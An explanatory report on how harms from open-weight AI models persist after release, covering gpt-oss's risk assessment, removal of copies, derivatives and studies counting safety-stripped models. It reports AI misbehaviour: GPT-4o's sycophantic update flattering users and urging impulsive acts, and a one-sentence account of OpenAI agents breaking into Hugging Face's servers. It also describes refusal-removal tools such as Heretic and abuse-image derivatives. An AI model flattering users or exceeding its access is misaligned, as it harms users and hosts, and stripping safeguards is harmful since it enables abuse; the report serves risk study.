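# How the harms of open-weight AI models persist after release, and how risk assessments account for them

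## Open-weight releases and the risk assessment that precedes them

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over a huge quantity of examples, and once training ends they determine what the model produces for any input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API).

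The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers who publish a model's weights keep back the training code and data. Open-weight models are therefore usually not "open source", though people often call them that. Withholding the code and data hinders scientists who want to reproduce the training, but it does very little to prevent misuse, because anyone who has the weights can run the model.

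Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Harm from the model, or the means to cause it, can therefore persist after the developer stops distributing the weights. This persistence makes the developer's decision to publish them, and the risk assessment behind it, especially important.

### What a release hands over

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 116.8 billion weights in a 60.8 GiB file, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Training took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, equivalent to about 240 years on a single chip. The model runs on one chip with 80 GB of memory, and people who download it pay only to run it because the training is already done.

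In its report on widely available models, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, describes three effects of publishing a model's weights. Users can customise the model, most often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. They can run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone. The developer can no longer control or see what users do with the model.

The loss of control is easiest to see in the safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harmful use. Some of these operate outside the model. A developer whose servers handle every request can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse, ban accounts, patch faults and withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic banned accounts that had used its closed model, Claude, in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models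 are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic could do so partly because it runs the system itself. A developer can publish a filter alongside open weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially switch the filter off.

Training builds other safeguards into the weights themselves, so every downloaded copy has them until someone changes the weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Refusals are the weaker of the two protections. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used further training to bring gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while keeping its general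 abilities intact. A model whose trained refusals have been deliberately removed is a safety-stripped model, though the people who make such models tend to call them "uncensored" or "abliterated".

Restoring knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data should be harder than removing its refusals, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which data filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. But Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss, which was trained on filtered data, performed similarly on biology to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had not had the same reduction in biological training data. We therefore can't infer how much protection a safeguard provides from its presence in the released weights.

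### A rollback and a release

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between closed and open release with two OpenAI models from the same year. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

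OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline of the repair. Staff monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything.

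OpenAI had missed the fault in its review before launch. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released it. The missed fault did less harm than it might have because OpenAI could monitor the model after release and reverse the change.

A little over three months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, at more than 3 million a month. If this model had had a comparable fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and taken the old one down, but existing copies would have kept working unchanged, and no one could have made their holders update. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that it can't add mitigations or revoke access when attackers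 fine-tune a released model.

If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, OpenAI would also have had more trouble noticing the fault. It caught the problem through signals from its own service, and it receives no such signals from a model that runs on other people's hardware. This lack of feedback may matter as much as the inability to undo a release, which discussions of open weights tend to focus on.

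Rolling back GPT-4o did not undo the advice it had already given people over those few days. Closed weights can also be stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. They observe that taking an open-weight model off the main hosting platforms still puts it out of reach of many casual misusers.

### The assessment, step by step

Companies' safety frameworks and, increasingly, laws shape what a developer does before release. A typical assessment starts with threat scenarios, then covers capability tests, safeguards and residual risk, and ends with a decision about release. The gpt-oss release illustrates each step.

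Assessors first ask who could do what damage, and with what resources. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed a capable adversary who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

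Assessors next test the model's capabilities. They can't test directly whether a model helps someone build a weapon, so they use substitutes. One of OpenAI's tests had 108 questions, each about how to fix a serious error in a laboratory protocol. The median expert among 19 PhD scientists scored 42%, and every model scored lower. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, every model scored above the human average of 40%. Results like these are not enough on their own to judge a model's risk. OpenAI also ran its tests on versions of gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned to be dangerous. This is a tampering evaluation, a test of what a model can do after someone has modified its weights to defeat its safeguards.

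The assessors then ask what would prevent those capabilities from causing harm. For a closed model, the answer can provide much of the argument that deployment is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a study of how developers might justify a deployment, distinguishes inability arguments, that the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions, from control arguments, that surrounding measures would prevent one. Control arguments depend on assumptions about the setting, such as that the weights are secure or that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service. Open release deliberately makes the weights public and leaves nobody to enforce the terms. OpenAI's case for gpt-oss was therefore close to a pure inability argument, that even the maliciously fine-tuned version was too weak to reach "High".

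Clymer and colleagues expect developers to argue at first that their models are unable to cause serious harm, and to rely more on control measures as the models become more powerful. A developer of open weights cannot make that shift, so if its models keep improving, its main argument for releasing them will eventually stop holding.

Residual risk is what remains after assessors account for safeguards. Some developers judge it as marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to a baseline of what people could already do with other models and tools. OpenAI found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's score. Two of the three models in that comparison came out during the testing, which gives an idea of how fast a baseline changes.

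A period of use also enters the assessment at this step, often without much discussion. Any estimate of residual risk must specify a length of time, because a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over three months is a very different claim from a 0.1% chance over ten years. The deployment window is the period of use that an assessment covers, usually the months around launch. Clymer and colleagues use the term for the time during which a system operates in its deployment setting. Under their definition of a safety case, the developer must show that the probability of catastrophe *during the window* is below an acceptable threshold. To extend the window, the developer has to go through a reassessment, much as a nuclear plant has to renew its licence.

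Assessing risk over a limited period and then reassessing is sensible for a closed model, because the developer can switch the model off if better tools make it more dangerous than expected. With open weights, a later reassessment can inform the next release and warn people, but nobody can end the use of the model already released. If better models soon displace a weak open-weight model, it may do little extra harm after the assessed period, so leaving those later years out of the assessment may matter little.

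*Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* makes a different criticism of the safety-case literature. It points out that engineers in fields such as aerospace argue for safety over a system's whole life, while much of the work on AI covers only whether a finished system is safe to deploy. The paper mainly criticises this work for neglecting the development that comes before launch. Assessing safety only at deployment also leaves out most of what follows an open release.

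In the final step, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity even after malicious fine-tuning. Outside reviewers had made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent, and published the weights. This process involved more outside scrutiny than a purely internal sign-off, but OpenAI still decided for itself how much risk was acceptable. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established mechanism for checking such judgments before release.

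Several writers conclude that developers need to take precautions earlier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every action before release matters more because release is irreversible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, want developers to set lower capability thresholds for concern for open models, since they can't rely on restricted access to reduce part of the risk.

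### What continues after the window

Take an image generator whose developer publishes the weights and later withdraws them.

- A copy is the same model held or hosted elsewhere, including compressed versions that behave much the same: a user who downloaded the generator before the withdrawal still has it and can pass it on.
- A derivative is a model that someone makes by changing released weights: another user fine-tunes a copy of the generator so that it produces sexual images of children.
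- An output is whatever a copy or derivative generates: those images can go on circulating even if every version of the generator disappears.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Harm can also grow without a new release, when people get more out of the same weights by using more computing power to run them, better tools, new data or further training. These improvements are post-release capability gains.

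The benefits of open weights also persist after release. Some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights, which an API does not give. Researchers who have downloaded a model can also keep studying that exact version for years. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own machines, which keeps confidential data in-house, and the developer cannot later withdraw the model. Smaller firms can build products without paying for the original training, which weakens the hold of a few large companies on the market. An assessment that counted benefits and harms over different lengths of time would be lopsided.

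Defence is the most disputed benefit of open weights. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate, CBS News reported, because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified its analysis as an attack. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights and arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. Responding days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

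## How copies spread and survive removal

A developer who regrets an open release can delete its own repository, the online folder from which people download the model. The effect of deleting it depends on how many copies other people have already made, where they keep them and how easily new users can find one.

### From one upload to many copies

People can copy a model within hours of its release. In 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code.

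Large models are awkward to run in their published form, so users compress them. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight less precisely. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits, which is small enough for many laptops. The compressed model loses only a little accuracy. People who compress models often publish the results from their own accounts, in several formats for different programs and machines.

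Some copies also end up in the registry of Ollama, a program for running models on a home computer. A user can download and start a model from the registry with a single command. Someone who gets a model this way may never visit the developer's page, and won't notice if the developer deletes it.

### The 10a Labs study

The most detailed count of such copies covers safety-stripped models and comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), by Garcia, May and colleagues at the AI security company 10a Labs. They searched Hugging Face for repositories uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese terms. They also went through everything published by 15 prolific makers of these models. The two searches produced 17,727 candidates.

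GPT-5 then sorted the candidates into categories and rejected 30% as false positives. Of the remaining 12,360 repositories, 3,471 were first uploads of models whose refusals someone had removed, 8,164 were compressed copies of such uploads, 547 were merges of several models and 178 were malicious datasets.

The originals had an average of 2.4 repackagings each, but the number varied widely. Other accounts had repackaged the 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai, about 1,800 times, an average of more than nine times each. Without huihui-ai, the overall average drops to about 1.9, and some originals may have no repackagings.

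Making safety-stripped models and repackaging them are mostly separate activities. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals. Of these, 61% produced only one, and just 24% also redistributed models. Among the 1,011 or more redistributors, three accounts published 52% of all repackagings: mradermacher (36%), Triangle104 (11%) and RichardErkhov (4%). The true concentration may be higher, since RichardErkhov describes himself as part of "Team mradermacher". Only 6% of the more than 26,000 models he has converted are safety-stripped, so much of this copying is a by-product of a general service for people who want smaller files.

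Production rose after November 2025, when producers began using Heretic, a free tool that automates the removal of refusals. Garcia and colleagues counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Removing refusals had previously required a working knowledge of a model's internals, but Heretic does it with one command. The Financial Times used it to remove refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

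Heretic probably explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the later period, other methods produced roughly 155 models a month, still well above the earlier rate. Some of those may be unlabeled Heretic models, because the makers of 21% of all the originals didn't say how they had altered them.

Garcia and colleagues also searched GitHub for software built on these models and narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications. Of these, 37% were general-purpose chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing tools. The researchers classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning that people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes. The malicious category is fairly broad, covering hacking, fraud and malware but also any content that specifically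 exploits the lack of safeguards. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) in total, an average of seven each, so many probably have very few users.

The study's keyword search also misses models whose names and descriptions don't contain the search terms. GPT-5 made a single pass, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgments or estimated its error rate. The search left out private repositories, direct downloads and the Chinese platforms ModelScope and Gitee. Other counts give different totals, partly because they use different labels and dates. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported more than 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

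Most importantly, the study counts repositories, not uses. Several repositories can hold the same weights, and a repository with a million downloads counts the same as one with none. Garcia and colleagues conclude that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce availability, but they did not measure how availability changed after a set of removals. All 8,164 repackagings were also on Hugging Face. The GitHub data show that people get models from Ollama too, but the study does not count the copies there. Its figures are good evidence that models remain available after the account that first published them is gone, but weaker evidence that they would remain available if Hugging Face decided to remove them.

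### The chance that a copy survives

Suppose someone tries to remove every public copy of a model, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.9. With n copies, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one copy, 27% for three and 65% for ten. The average model in the 10a Labs data, with one original and 2.4 repackagings, is close to the three-copy case, and the average huihui-ai model is close to the ten-copy case.

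The result depends heavily on whether copies are removed independently. A host deciding whether a model breaks its rules may delete all the copies at once or leave them all up. If one decision covers every copy and has a 90% chance of going against the model, the chance that at least one copy survives is 10%, however many copies there are. In the middle column below, there is a 50% chance that one decision covers all the copies and a 50% chance that each copy gets a separate decision. In every column, each copy has a 90% chance of removal.

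| Public copies | Separate decisions | Even chance of either | One decision for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |

A dominant host similarly lowers the chance that at least one copy survives. If eight of ten copies are on one host that deletes them together, and two other hosts have one copy each, only three independent decisions remain, and the chance of survival drops from 65% to 27%. For the same reason, a large number of repackagings can make a model seem more durable than it is. Garcia and colleagues found 73 repackagings of a model that Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, had commissioned. If removals were independent, the chance that at least one would survive would be above 99.9%, but all 73 were on Hugging Face.

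Deleting all the copies together is difficult. A host can recognise exact duplicates by their hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. But compressing a model changes the file and therefore its hash, so a search for the original's hash would miss compressed copies. The host would have to look for those by name, stated parent model or account.

Action against accounts would reach many copies because a few redistributors make most of them. Removing the three largest redistributors' accounts would still leave an average of about 1.1 repackagings per original. The profile of one of the three, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 repackagings after 10a Labs had collected its data. Garcia and colleagues write that these models persist as downstream copies, though they don't report how many they found again.

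A second sweep as effective as the first would reduce the chance that at least one of ten copies survives from 65% to about 10%, if nobody uploaded more copies in between. But news of a removal can prompt people to make more copies while the host is still trying to remove them.

The calculation covers only public copies. Somebody almost certainly has a private copy of a popular model too, so removal can only change how many people are able to find and run a copy.

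### Llama, Stable Diffusion and Civitai

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for access. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a link to the full set appeared on the forum 4chan, and users promptly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta filed takedown requests, and Hugging Face complied.

The 4chan link was a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that the model was easy to get through a variety of torrents. In a notice to GitHub on 20 March, Meta (2023) objected to a repository called llama-dl and claimed that all or most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed its rights. GitHub removed all 403 repositories in the network together, but llama-dl contained a script for downloading the weights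 from elsewhere, so the removal did not affect the weights themselves. The repository's owner contested the claim in a counter-notice (GitHub, 2023).

The leaked LLaMA model became harder to find through Hugging Face and GitHub, but the torrents stayed up. In June, Senator Josh Hawley and a colleague wrote to Meta about the model's "unrestrained availability" (Hawley, 2023). The following month, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed many commercial uses. After that, people probably had much less reason to look for the leaked model. Copies of a model can persist for years without adding much risk if its successor is better and just as easy to obtain.

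Meta based its takedown requests on copyright, since it had not given the public permission to share the weights. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss, because the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone redistribute the model. OpenAI can't revoke that permission for people who comply with the licence.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, had a licence that allowed redistribution. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. In August 2024 the company Runway removed it from Hugging Face, as ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described this as a planned retirement of research models it had not actively maintained. A Berkeley researcher had recently asked the company why the model was still public.

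The removal mainly caused trouble for software that looked up files on the original page by name. Shortly before the removal, that page had 11,200 likes and 214 discussion threads, according to Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page. On 30 August, dn6, a developer working on a library for running image models, warned that one of the library's loading functions would now fail for some users. People who had already saved the model on their machines could keep using it.

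Workarounds were easy to find. The maintainer of one application replaced the missing model with a mirror, a duplicate repository, and noted the change in Hugging Face's *Commit History*. When aki0327 later asked on the Hugging Face forum why the original page no longer loaded, another user pointed to a mirror with the same content. Comfy-Org, which maintains a popular program for running image models, also posted an archive. It says on its Hugging Face page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, that one of the files is identical to Runway's and has the same hash.

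The main mirror was still heavily downloaded long after Runway removed the original. Hugging Face showed 3.77 million monthly downloads for the mirror in April 2025 and 2.36 million by November. The list *Image Generation* on Hugging Face showed 1.51 million in March 2026. Automated downloads inflate these numbers, so they don't measure how many people use the model. Runway's removal can't explain the fall, because the mirror was available throughout and newer image models had become much better. Even so, an assessment that covered only the months around the 2022 release would have missed most of this use.

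The same list from March 2026 includes two other copies, with 163,000 and about 1,000 downloads, so the main mirror had roughly 90% of the downloads among the three. If Hugging Face deleted the main mirror, most automatic downloads would break at first, and users would have to find one of the smaller copies. Hugging Face also hosts those, so it could remove all three together.

The removals at Civitai, a site for sharing image models, involved far more files. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models that reproduce the likeness of real people. Most of these models were small add-on files for image generators, and most of the people they depicted were women, including celebrities and lesser-known internet personalities. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models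 of Real People*, more than 5,000 then reappeared on Hugging Face.

Civitai had given uploaders notice of the ban, and users organised on the chat service Discord to archive the models before and after it took effect. Some shared a tool that uploaded them to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the files generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People who knew about a separate website could enter a model's old name, link or hash there and get sample images and the address of a mirror.

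About one in ten of the deleted models were public again by the time of the report. This is a minimum, since it excludes other sites and private copies, and volunteers were still uploading. Still, of these cases, this one is the best evidence that a mass removal can make many models harder to get. Roughly 45,000 had not reappeared on Hugging Face, and those that had were much harder to find by accident.

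### Why removal can still reduce use

People who favour removing models from the main hosts can argue that removal reduces use even if some copies survive, because most people use what is easy to find. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most popular models on its site, 0.01% of the total, received 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each. A surviving copy in an obscure repository may therefore get almost no use.

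The 10a Labs data support this argument, although the study emphasizes persistence. New applications built on safety-stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, before Heretic increased the supply of models and while Ollama was growing. Of these applications, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models powers 30% of them, which Garcia and colleagues attribute mainly to its default availability in Ollama's registry. If convenience drives use this strongly, making the models less convenient to obtain should reduce it. Casper and colleagues also expect use to fall when a host stops serving a model, but nobody has measured by how much.

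Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that Hugging Face had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up. A casual user who can't find one safety-stripped model can pick another, so a host has to act against a whole category, as Civitai did, to make much difference.

The value of removal also depends on the kind of harm. Sexual images of real people come largely from many users with little skill or patience, so each user who gives up looking for a model may mean one fewer victim. A biological attack would need only one capable group, and a group with the expertise and seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed in its gpt-oss tests could certainly find a torrent. Assessors can reasonably expect removal to reduce the number of casual misusers, but should give it almost no weight against a determined attacker.

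## Fine-tuned versions and the harms they carry forward

People who download a model often change it before they use it or pass it on. Some of these derivatives lack a safeguard that the parent model had, and others can do something harmful that it couldn't. A derivative may also inherit a fault that neither the parent model's developer nor the derivative's maker knew about.

The derivative's weights are W + Δ, where W is the parent's weights and Δ is the adjustments that fine-tuning makes to them. Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less. It leaves W unchanged and trains a small add-on that supplies Δ. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the add-on might be two narrow grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which are multiplied to give a full-sized Δ. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, compared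 with 16.8 million in the original grid, so the add-on is a small file that is easy to share. People can also merge two or more models by combining their weights, without any new training data.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed all 1.86 million models that Hugging Face listed at the time. Someone who uploads a derivative can name its parent in the metadata, and the study used this information to build family trees of models.

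The family tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations. IBM's original has 18 children, five fine-tuned versions and 13 compressed copies. Only two of the children have children themselves, and both are fine-tuned versions. Compressed copies are generally much less likely than fine-tuned models to have descendants. Many families consist mainly of direct children of one popular model, but some lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

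Laufer and colleagues also compared the metadata of related models and found that, on average, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, each model would resemble its parent more than its sibling, so fine-tuned models seem to change in similar directions.

In 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it, the licence changed about 15% of the time, usually to a more permissive one. Google's licence for its Gemma models prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the terms. When a derivative's licence differs from Gemma's, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such restrictions. Changing the licence label doesn't necessarily cancel Google's terms in law, but people who download the derivative may never see them.

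A derivative's model card, the page that describes the model and its risks, is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording suggests that a program wrote them.

Laufer and colleagues measured how people describe models, so their results don't show whether the models' behaviour drifts in the same way. Their trees also leave out derivatives whose makers didn't name the parent, and makers who are breaking the parent's licence have a good reason not to name it.

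To find out how many downloads go to derivatives, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. Annotators then examined 2,875 models that had each been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. Together these models received 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face has attributed the same 49.6% to just 200 models. If that figure comes from this sample, downloads are less concentrated than it suggests.)

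In the sample, 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models made by continuing the parent's original type of training, and 4% to compressed models, so at least 41% went to derivatives or compressed copies. Longpre and colleagues put the share for models modified two or more times at 7%, but this figure is uncertain because their figures for individual second-round methods total 16%.

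Most of these derivatives are probably harmless, since the sample includes many models that sort text or recognise images. Still, a developer that assesses only the model it publishes leaves out a large part of what people will download. It may also not know who makes the derivatives. Models from companies fell from about 70% of downloads before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while models from individual users with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%.

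### Why a corrected parent doesn't correct its descendants

Suppose a developer finds a fault in a model's weights, W, and publishes corrected weights, W + F. A derivative already fine-tuned from W is still W + Δ. Its maker could repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights, but only if they still have the data and are willing to do the work. They could also add both changes to get W + F + Δ. This may work if F is small, but training produced Δ for the old weights, so the combination could weaken the correction or the derivative's abilities, and someone would have to test it.

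The problem gets worse with each generation. If half of all makers updated their models, and each could update only after the parent model's maker had, a correction would reach one in 32 models five generations down. Nobody has measured the real rate. A developer could publish a warning instead, but a derivative's users will see it only if its maker passes it on, which seems unlikely when the model cards get much shorter.

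Removing harmful material from a training dataset doesn't fix models already trained on it. In August 2024, ABC News reported that the researchers behind LAION, a huge index of online images used to train Stable Diffusion, had removed more than 2,000 links to suspected child sexual abuse imagery. The clean-up protects models trained on the new index, but it had no effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people were still downloading millions of times a month in 2025, or on the derivatives they had made from it.

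When customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, both the original and the fine-tuned version stay on the developer's servers. If the developer finds a serious fault, it can withdraw both without the customers' consent.

### How derivatives lose safeguards

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. Both models then complied with harmful requests more often, though the effect was smaller than with harmful examples. Ordinary data probably weakens safety training because it trains the model to follow instructions but contains little that would reinforce its refusals.

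GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, so the problem isn't specific to open weights. But OpenAI can test a customer's fine-tuned version and refuse to run it. A small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer customers' questions would have to do its own safety tests, and may not realise it needs to.

Other people remove safeguards on purpose. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested "uncensored" language models made by four methods, 12 for each method, along with the models they were derived from. They gave every model 55 harmful requests and recorded how often it answered without refusing.

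| How people made the derivatives | Parents answered | Derivatives answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful data or data without refusals | 21% | 78% |
| Removing refusals directly | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 72% | 68% |

Fine-tuning and direct removal both turned models that usually refused into models that usually answered. The merged and compressed models mostly inherited this behaviour from parent models that already answered. Twelve derivatives per method is a small sample. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so a useless answer could count as compliance. But they also had two AI models rate how harmful the answers were, and the ratings showed the same pattern.

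Press tests in May 2026 showed how easy it has become to deliberately remove a model's safeguards. Besides its ten-minute test on Llama 3.3, the Financial Times ran tests with Alice, an AI security company, in which altered models answered requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, according to its report carried by The Irish Times. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, said he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Alice's chief executive told NPR, in the report carried by WXXI News, that work once done by senior data scientists now needs only internet access and a laptop costing about $400. He sells AI security, and the largest models need more expensive hardware, but the Financial Times' own test supports his general point.

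Google told the Financial Times that the removal of refusals was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not release versions it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

If people can remove a model's refusals on the day it is released, even the shortest deployment window will include versions without them. An assessor can account for this at launch by assuming that the refusals will be gone, as OpenAI did when it tested modified versions of gpt-oss.

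### The 11,598 "uncensored" models

Lin and colleagues also tried to count uncensored language models on Hugging Face. The site had more than 700,000 language models, and installing one takes at least ten minutes, so installing them all one by one would take over 13 years. Many model cards don't mention safeguards. The researchers therefore inferred whether a model was uncensored from its relationships to other models and datasets.

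They collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models, and 1,309 datasets used to train them. They then built a graph linking each parent model or dataset to the models derived from it. Using published descriptions, they labelled 2,436 models and 171 datasets by hand and trained a neural network to infer the remaining labels. For example, the network would probably label a model as uncensored if it was fine-tuned from an uncensored parent on toxic material, even if its model card had no information about safeguards.

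The network labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. On models the researchers had labelled themselves, it was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple keyword search. The researchers had based their labels on descriptions of the models, so this mainly shows that the network could reproduce their judgments about descriptions. In a much smaller test of behaviour, 84 supposedly uncensored models answered 69% of harmful requests, while 22 models with safeguards answered 23%.

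This count is close to the 12,360 repositories in the 10a Labs study, but the two studies counted different things. Many of Lin and colleagues' "uncensored" models are not safety-stripped, because they never had refusals to remove. One of these is Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded model in the collection. The second most liked model is r1-1776, which the company Perplexity made from DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese government censorship. About three-quarters of the collection are compressed versions of other models.

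The download figures need the same caution. The models average 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total, but the ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of that. Mistral-7B-v0.1 has almost 20 million, while only 8% of the models have more than 10,000. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had 13 million downloads in total. These figures are more relevant to deliberate removal, but they are his claims about his own tool.

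Of the 11,598 models, 1,916 (16.5%) had Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label. Lin and colleagues treat these as the models Hugging Face had flagged, but uploaders can add the label themselves, so Hugging Face may have flagged fewer. People can still download labeled models.

The researchers also looked for the models on five other hosting sites and found 3,826 of them, about a third, including 1,670 on the Chinese platform ModelScope. The 10a Labs study had not covered other hosts, so this is better evidence that many such models would remain available if Hugging Face deleted them.

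### Models made to depict real people

A general image generator can often draw a film star because photographs of the star are common in its training data. It usually can't draw someone with a few thousand Instagram followers, but a small add-on can give it that ability.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) provide the best count of these add-ons in *Deepfakes on Demand*. They collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024, and found 34,439 with a total of 14.9 million downloads, or about 430 each on average. Uploaders had tagged 80% as LoRA add-ons. Some makers reported using as few as 20 pictures of the person, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes.

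The models came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them, but half the accounts uploaded only one each. Banning the most active accounts would slow production, but many other people know how to make these models.

Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 derivatives of two families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out those with few downloads and classified the rest by hand from their names and descriptions. They judged that 2,083 depicted real people, 96% of them women. The 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models on Civitai were mainly of actresses and musicians, but 14 depicted performers in adult films and 13 internet personalities. One person depicted by a model on the site had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

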